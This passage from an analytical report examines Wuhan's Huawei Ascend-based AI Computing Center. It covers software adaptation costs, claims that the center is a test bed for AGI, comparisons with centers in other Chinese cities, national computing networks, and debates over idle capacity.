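In *MindVL*, Huawei engineers Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that developers cannot run the main Nvidia training frameworks directly on Ascend, and that simple adaptation is expensive and slows the programs down. They therefore built a dedicated framework. When they found that CANN handled convolutions (a standard image-processing operation) inefficiently, they replaced them with equivalent matrix multiplications. The fix is clever, but most small companies would struggle even to find the cause of the slowdown.

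Chen and colleagues' smaller model averaged 86.5 on six tests of image and document understanding, against 86.4 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They emphasize that they used only about a tenth as much training data, but the comparison is a little generous because they started from image and language components that Alibaba had already trained. A more useful test for prospective Ascend users compared models trained on the same data with the team's own framework and with one from the Nvidia ecosystem. The benchmark scores differed by no more than 1.5 points, so Ascend can produce comparably good models once capable engineers have done the adaptation.

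The main obstacles are weaker software tools and fewer outside developers who know the system, rather than the chips. Chen and colleagues list the Ascend 910B, a successor to the chip with which Wuhan opened, at 376 to 400 teraflops for 16-bit numbers, compared with 312 for Nvidia's A100. The 910B has less memory, with 64 gigabytes compared with the A100's 80.

Running a finished model can be difficult too. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) describes getting two large models to work on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. This took twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's adapter for vLLM, a popular program for serving models. One fault silently corrupted the output. Others appeared only under load, so Yu added a monitor that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Speed peaked at about four simultaneous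 streams of requests and fell with more.

Both models eventually worked correctly, but Yu concludes that most of the total cost is engineering effort, not hardware. That is probably too pessimistic for the average user in Wuhan. Yu chose complicated models that use the least mature parts of the software, and tested only one machine and one software series. A company adapting a common image-recognition model should have fewer problems.

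The best economic argument for a shared center is that it can reduce these costs. If twenty companies run into the same fault and each needs two weeks to find a solution, they spend forty weeks in total. A support engineer at the center could solve it once and give all of them a tested version of the software. Yu recommends keeping fixes in a reusable set and sharing them with other developers, for much the same reason. The 2023 incentive plan offered help from engineers, so the organizers evidently recognized the need.

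The saving depends on how similar the users' problems are. Many of Yu's faults arose from particular combinations of features, and each new software version required more testing. A center with 300 companies in different industries may face many problems that occur only once. The number of support engineers in Wuhan and the usual time for moving a model there are not publicly known. Even with good support, users end up with code adapted to Ascend and must redo some of the work if they leave.

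### The center as a test bed for general AI

Hannas and colleagues see the center as part of a Chinese effort to test, in Wuhan, a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Most large language models learn from a fixed collection of text, but in their account the Wuhan projects would place AI in factories, public services and daily life, where it could keep learning from what happens. They say the government would extend the approach nationwide if it worked.

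The computing centers form the bottom layer of this scheme. Hannas and colleagues take the layers from a Wuhan government description of the local AI industry, which puts chips and computing first, models such as those of Wuhan AI Research second, and companies that apply AI third. They add their own interpretation that the companies in the third layer also serve as "grist for the evolving AGI platform".

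Some evidence supports this view. The center's partners spoke of general AI from the start, and the Institute of Automation describes its research goal as AI that can evolve in "open and complex environments". Zidong Taichu's expansion from text and pictures to sensor signals and robots is also consistent with this view. But AI laboratories around the world advertise progress toward AGI, and sensor data has ordinary industrial uses.

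The argument is weakest on how the AI would learn from the city. A common AGI system could learn from the center's customers only if their data or experience went back into a shared model. Yangtze Computing instead describes a company renting chips, training a model for its own purposes and taking it to a factory. Hannas and colleagues do not document any arrangement for the center to collect its customers' data for Zidong Taichu.

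Hannas and colleagues' other main example is the "social simulator" of the Peking University institute in Wuhan, a virtual society in which software agents imitate people so that officials can try out policies. Its developers presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and describe a system with millions of simulated people. Hannas and colleagues write that the Wuhan projects "depend" on the city's AI infrastructure, including the AI Computing Center. They show that the institute and the center are in the same development zone, but cite no contract, technical paper or statement showing that the simulator runs on the center's machines.

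The simulation may still run at the center, since the center serves universities and a simulation of this size needs a lot of computing. But the institute could also use the Supercomputing Center, one of the telecom companies' centers in Wuhan, or machines in Beijing, where its parent university and several of its collaborators are based.

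## The Wuhan model compared with centers in other cities

Wuhan's center combined four features that another city could copy: a local government as sponsor, Huawei's chips and software throughout, prefabricated rooms for quick construction, and a program to sign up nearby companies and universities. Some of these features also appear in Huawei's later centers in other cities. It is harder to show that those cities copied Wuhan, because they bought from the same supplier and followed the same national policy.

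### The claim to be first

Huawei advertises the center as the "first AI infrastructure in China destined for public services". This claim is limited to public services, as Wuhan did not have the first large Ascend system. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-owned laboratory in Shenzhen, launched the first phase of its Cloud Brain II on November 29, 2019. It ran on a Huawei Atlas 900 cluster and had 100 petaflops, according to Huawei's *ファーウェイとPCLがCloud Brain IIを構築し、1000 PFLOPS規模でのAIクラスターの新章へと歩みだす* (2019). The Wuhan center opened with the same capacity eighteen months later. By November 2020, before construction in Wuhan had begun, Cloud Brain II led the IO500, a world ranking of storage performance, as Shenzhen Daily's *Pengcheng Cloud Brain II tops rankings* (2020) reports.

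Cloud Brain II mainly supported basic research, while Wuhan's center sought customers in local industry. However, *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System of the Peng Cheng Cloud* (Gao, 2020) also lists providing computing power, data and models to the wider AI community among the laboratory's aims. Wuhan can still reasonably claim the first city-sponsored Ascend center for local companies. Huawei's claim is broader because it also covers centers that use other companies' chips, but Huawei does not compare Wuhan's center with those.

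### Four other cities

Tianjin's center is the best documented. Huawei and the city's Hebei district established it, according to Yang (2023). Li reports that its first 58 contracted users were 35 companies and 23 universities and research institutes. In the northeastern port of Dalian, a local company invested in the center and runs it, according to China Daily's *Dalian AI computing center wins national recognition* (2023). Most of the other figures below come from CAICT's 2025 report and, for Xi'an, from CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023). A dash marks a detail missing from these sources.

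| City | Opening | Capacity | Investor | Operator | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | May 2021 | 100P, later 400P | — | — | More than 400 companies (2025) |
| Tianjin | March 2023 | 300P planned | Hebei district and Huawei, shares unknown | — | 58 under contract (2023) |
| Dalian | December 2022 | — | Dalian Deta Holding | Dalian Deta Holding | 174 research teams, 55 companies (2025) |
| Xi'an | By mid-2023 | — | — | — | 153 institutions and companies (2023) |
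| Hangzhou | — | — | — | — | More than 500 companies and schools (2025) |

Huawei is explicitly involved in the Tianjin center, and the Hangzhou center's user manual has a section on Ascend. CAICT also reports Ascend hardware at a center in Chongqing, but not the center's opening date, capacity or user count. The accounts of Dalian and Xi'an cited here do not name the chips, though both centers are usually listed among Huawei's projects. Nanjing and Lichuan, a small city in Hubei, also have AI computing centers, but they may not belong in the comparison because CAICT does not identify their chips.

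Wuhan's count of more than 400 companies is newer than the figure of 300 from September 2024. CAICT still gives the capacity as 400 petaflops, so the center had apparently not expanded by late 2025, unless CAICT repeated an old number.

Of the Wuhan model's features, the effort to recruit local users recurs most clearly in other cities. Local governments also helped found the centers in Tianjin and Beijing, where Mentougou district was a partner in the Beijing Ascend AI Computing Center. Tianjin used 41 modular rooms and finished its first phase in under five months, close to the pace Huawei advertises for Wuhan. Dalian's center has a local operator, but Wuhan's operator is unknown, so no evidence shows that Dalian copied this feature from Wuhan.

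Dalian's center is intended for industry but depends heavily on researchers, with research teams holding about three quarters of its 229 main accounts. It had already served more than 200 universities, institutes and companies by July 2023, so it may have added few users after its first eight months, though the two counts may not be fully comparable.

### A common source is more likely than copying

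Huawei's marketing comes closest to presenting Wuhan as a model, using the center's 120-day construction time to sell modular data centers to other customers. No other city is known to have named Wuhan as its template, though such a statement could exist in a local planning document.

The timing also suggests that Huawei was already selling the package. Xuchang signed its agreement with the company in early 2021, months before Wuhan's center opened.

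The general idea also had backers outside Huawei. In December 2020 the State Information Center (2020), a central government research body, published guidance that defined an AI computing center as public infrastructure. The center would supply computing power, share data, help build an AI "ecosystem" and bring innovative companies together. Inspur, a rival server maker, has a copy of the guidance on its website. Dalian later described its own center as "one center, four platforms", with platforms for computing, incubating applications, developing local industry and training researchers. These functions partly overlap with those in the guidance. Wuhan was probably an early and prominent example of a design that Huawei and central government bodies were already promoting.

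### How the central government took up the centers

In February 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology invited applications for national public AI computing platforms. It approved nine that July and allowed 16 more to prepare, according to Zhengzhou Evening News (2023). The platforms were to offer affordable computing to researchers and companies and to join a national AI computing network. Dalian was among the nine. China Daily does not name the other eight, so it is unclear from its report whether Wuhan was one of them.

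More than sixty centers took part in the selection, but that June CAICT counted only 25 AI computing centers in operation and a little over 20 under construction. The applicants therefore probably included other kinds of facility. For instance, Zhengzhou's national supercomputing center received one of the 16 preparatory approvals.

In October 2023, MIIT and five other agencies issued their computing plan. It encouraged local governments to provide affordable computing to small companies and research institutions, as Wuhan's center does. It also called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half of the rack space held equipment. So the agencies were already worried about empty data centers while they were still encouraging cities to build.

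### Connecting the centers

A computing network lets a user submit a job without choosing a data center. Scheduling software looks for a center with suitable free chips, sends the program and data there, and returns the result. In principle, idle machines in one city could run jobs from another.

Hannas and colleagues describe Wuhan's centers as part of a computing network, China Computing NET (中国算力网). Its first phase opened in June 2022, according to Guo's *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (2026). It is unknown how much work the network has sent to or from Wuhan. Peng Cheng Laboratory runs a test platform that monitored about 72% of China's AI computing capacity by June 2026, according to the Hunan provincial government's *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026). But a laboratory official in the same article describes monitoring as a precondition for scheduling,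 so the 72% does not measure how much work is shared.

Guo writes that efficiency drops sharply when a network combines hardware from several manufacturers. A chain of Ascend centers avoids part of this problem by relying on one supplier, so a program prepared in Wuhan should need few changes to run in Tianjin.

Wuhan's location is a disadvantage. The city is outside the eight national hubs that held more than 80% of China's AI capacity by March 2026. A fast network can reduce this disadvantage, but operators looking for the cheapest electricity have more reason to build elsewhere.

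Wuhan launched its own network on July 9, 2024, a platform where computing centers in and around the city can offer capacity to customers. China Daily's *Wuhan Computing Power Public Service Platform established in Optics Valley* (2024) reports that the platform started with 14 providers and 4,226 petaflops of AI computing. The goal was 10,000 petaflops of high-performance computing within five years. If the AI center offered all of its 400 petaflops, it supplied about 9.5% of the initial AI computing.

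The article gives no figures for completed sales, and they may be small. CAICT reports that a similar platform in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, had gathered 3,555 petaflops from 20 centers but had served only 17 companies, with sales of about 24 million yuan. Hardware on that scale would cost around 15 billion yuan at the price per petaflop planned for Tianjin's center. Wuxi's centers probably sell most of their capacity directly, so the platform's sales are a poor measure of demand for computing.

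### The case for city centers

Supporters argue that a public center gives small companies access to machines they could not afford to buy. A company that needs a hundred chips for two weeks can rent them without having to maintain them. The argument is convincing when the alternative is buying hardware, but where commercial clouds offer the same service, it depends on price and technical help. Wuhan's prices are not public.

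The centers' small size may not limit these users much. CAICT estimates that 90% of training work consists of building or adapting industry models small enough for a center of Wuhan's size.

Local promotion of the Wuhan center uses a multiplier of 3 to 4, which matches a calculation that CAICT published in 2023. However, CAICT wrote of "economic output", which does not necessarily mean GDP. Part of CAICT's evidence is that computing capacity and GDP tend to rise together, but this would also happen if richer places bought more computers.

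Another benefit is a home market for Chinese chips, though the centers' direct purchases were probably modest. Even if each of the 25 centers operating in mid-2023 had Tianjin's planned 300 petaflops and used only the original Ascend 910, together they would have needed about 29,000 chips. Chinese manufacturers shipped more than 820,000 AI chips in 2024, according to figures CAICT cites from the research company IDC. The centers probably did more for Huawei by getting local developers to adapt their programs to Ascend.

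### How much capacity is idle?

Critics say that cities built too much data center capacity. In July 2025, a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025) cited four sources who put utilization at about 20% to 30%. It also counted more than 100 canceled projects in eighteen months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments tended to build without considering real demand because they expected state buyers.

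Later estimates are similar. CAICT figures in Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) show that users took up 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025, or 36.8%. A Tencent Cloud manager put average use below 30%, according to Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026).

These numbers measure different things, so they agree less than they seem to. The Tencent manager multiplied the chips' working speed (about 60% of their rated speed) by the share of capacity that centers keep loaded (about 50%). Only the load figure resembles CAICT's measure. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) lists five meanings of "utilization" in the industry, from the share of racks with equipment in them to the share of capacity that earns money. A customer may book every chip in a center and still get little useful work from them. The CodeGeeX team, for example, got about 12% of peak speed from the chips it used.

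CAICT's 36.8% probably doesn't cover all of China's AI chips either. The total of 3.8 billion chip-hours equals about 434,000 chips running for a year, whereas Chinese buyers acquired more than 2.7 million AI chips in 2024 alone. The figure may leave out much of what large internet companies run for themselves. Alibaba's chief executive says hardly any of his company's chips are idle. Such companies can be short of chips while local centers have a surplus, because a company that needs ten thousand closely linked chips cannot use a few hundred spare ones in each of thirty cities.

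The Wuhan center fits Guo's descriptions of both busy and underused centers. He writes that centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are running almost full, while those with lesser-known brands are mostly idle, and the Wuhan center uses Ascend. But he also names local state-owned platforms among the main holders of idle capacity, and puts utilization at 25% to 45% for most state-owned centers with around a thousand chips. The Wuhan center has local government backing and probably has between 1,000 and 1,600 chips.

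China Electronics Cloud, part of a state-owned electronics group, operates another center in the city, a 100-petaflop facility in the Wuhan Economic and Technological Development Zone. In June 2025 its local research manager said that utilization was close to 100%, according to Economic Daily's *加速构建人工智能产业生态* (2025). The center had fewer than ten customers, so one or two long leases could account for most of its use. The manager may also have counted chips that customers had reserved but were not using. The claim is evidence of demand for AI computing in Wuhan, but it reveals little about demand for the Wuhan Artificial Intelligence Computing Center, which has four times the capacity and different hardware.

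CAICT reports utilization rates above 80% at Ningbo's AI and supercomputing center, which has just over 40 user organizations, and at Lichuan's center. CAICT chose both as examples of success, so their rates are probably above average. Ningbo's example still shows that a center can be busy with few users.

### Small clusters and one supplier

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's national planning agency, responded to the surplus in 2025 by barring local governments from small computing projects. Reuters does not give the size limit, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover a new center the size of Wuhan's original 100-petaflop one. The agency also wanted projects to have a purchase agreement and meet a minimum utilization rate. Wuhan's center opened before these rules, and its early reports of strong interest might not have satisfied them.

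Dependence on Huawei carries a different risk. Wuhan also chose the company to build its municipal cloud, which opened in September 2021, according to Huawei Cloud's *Wuhan*. A city that relies on one supplier for both its computing center and its cloud has less bargaining power when it needs upgrades or support. In a shortage, a city that wants a few hundred more Ascend chips may also have to wait behind much larger customers. Huxiu estimates that China's leading chip factories can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for more than 4.2 million.

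Buying Nvidia chips would not have removed the risk, since American export controls later cut off the best ones. Using several Chinese brands would have spread the risk but worsened the software problems. For a center that opened in 2021, Ascend was a defensible choice, despite the cost of switching later.

### Where new capacity is going

Most of the growth in capacity now seems to come from companies with far larger sites. Guo says the three state telecom operators hold 28% of the market and are profitable overall. China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services grew 130% in the first half of 2026, and the company is developing gigawatt-scale data center parks, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). China Mobile's Jiangsu branch has 25,000 petaflops of computing capacity and uses Ascend chips, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *昇腾AI赋能江苏百业* (2026).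 Huawei can therefore still reach local customers without selling a center to their city.

Huawei also runs its own large sites, including cloud hubs in Gui'an, Ulanqab and Wuhu (Gizmochina, 2025). At Horinger in Inner Mongolia, it owns the chips in a data center that cost an estimated $6.4 billion and provides 170 megawatts for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Huawei supplied the machines for a public project in Wuhan, but at its own sites it rents out the computing and keeps the revenue, so it could compete with the cities that bought its equipment.

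Local governments are still building AI computing centers. Huxiu counts more than 500 in use in June 2026 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Chen (2026) finds in *Backlash vs boom* that towns and counties are winning some new data centers that large cities had wanted. Some local governments now work with a telecom operator. According to the Fujian provincial government (2026), a district bureau in Xiamen and China Mobile developed a center that offers more than 2,200 petaflops, partly by drawing on other facilities. The district still has a public center to promote, and China Mobile already has a network, a sales force and customers across the country.
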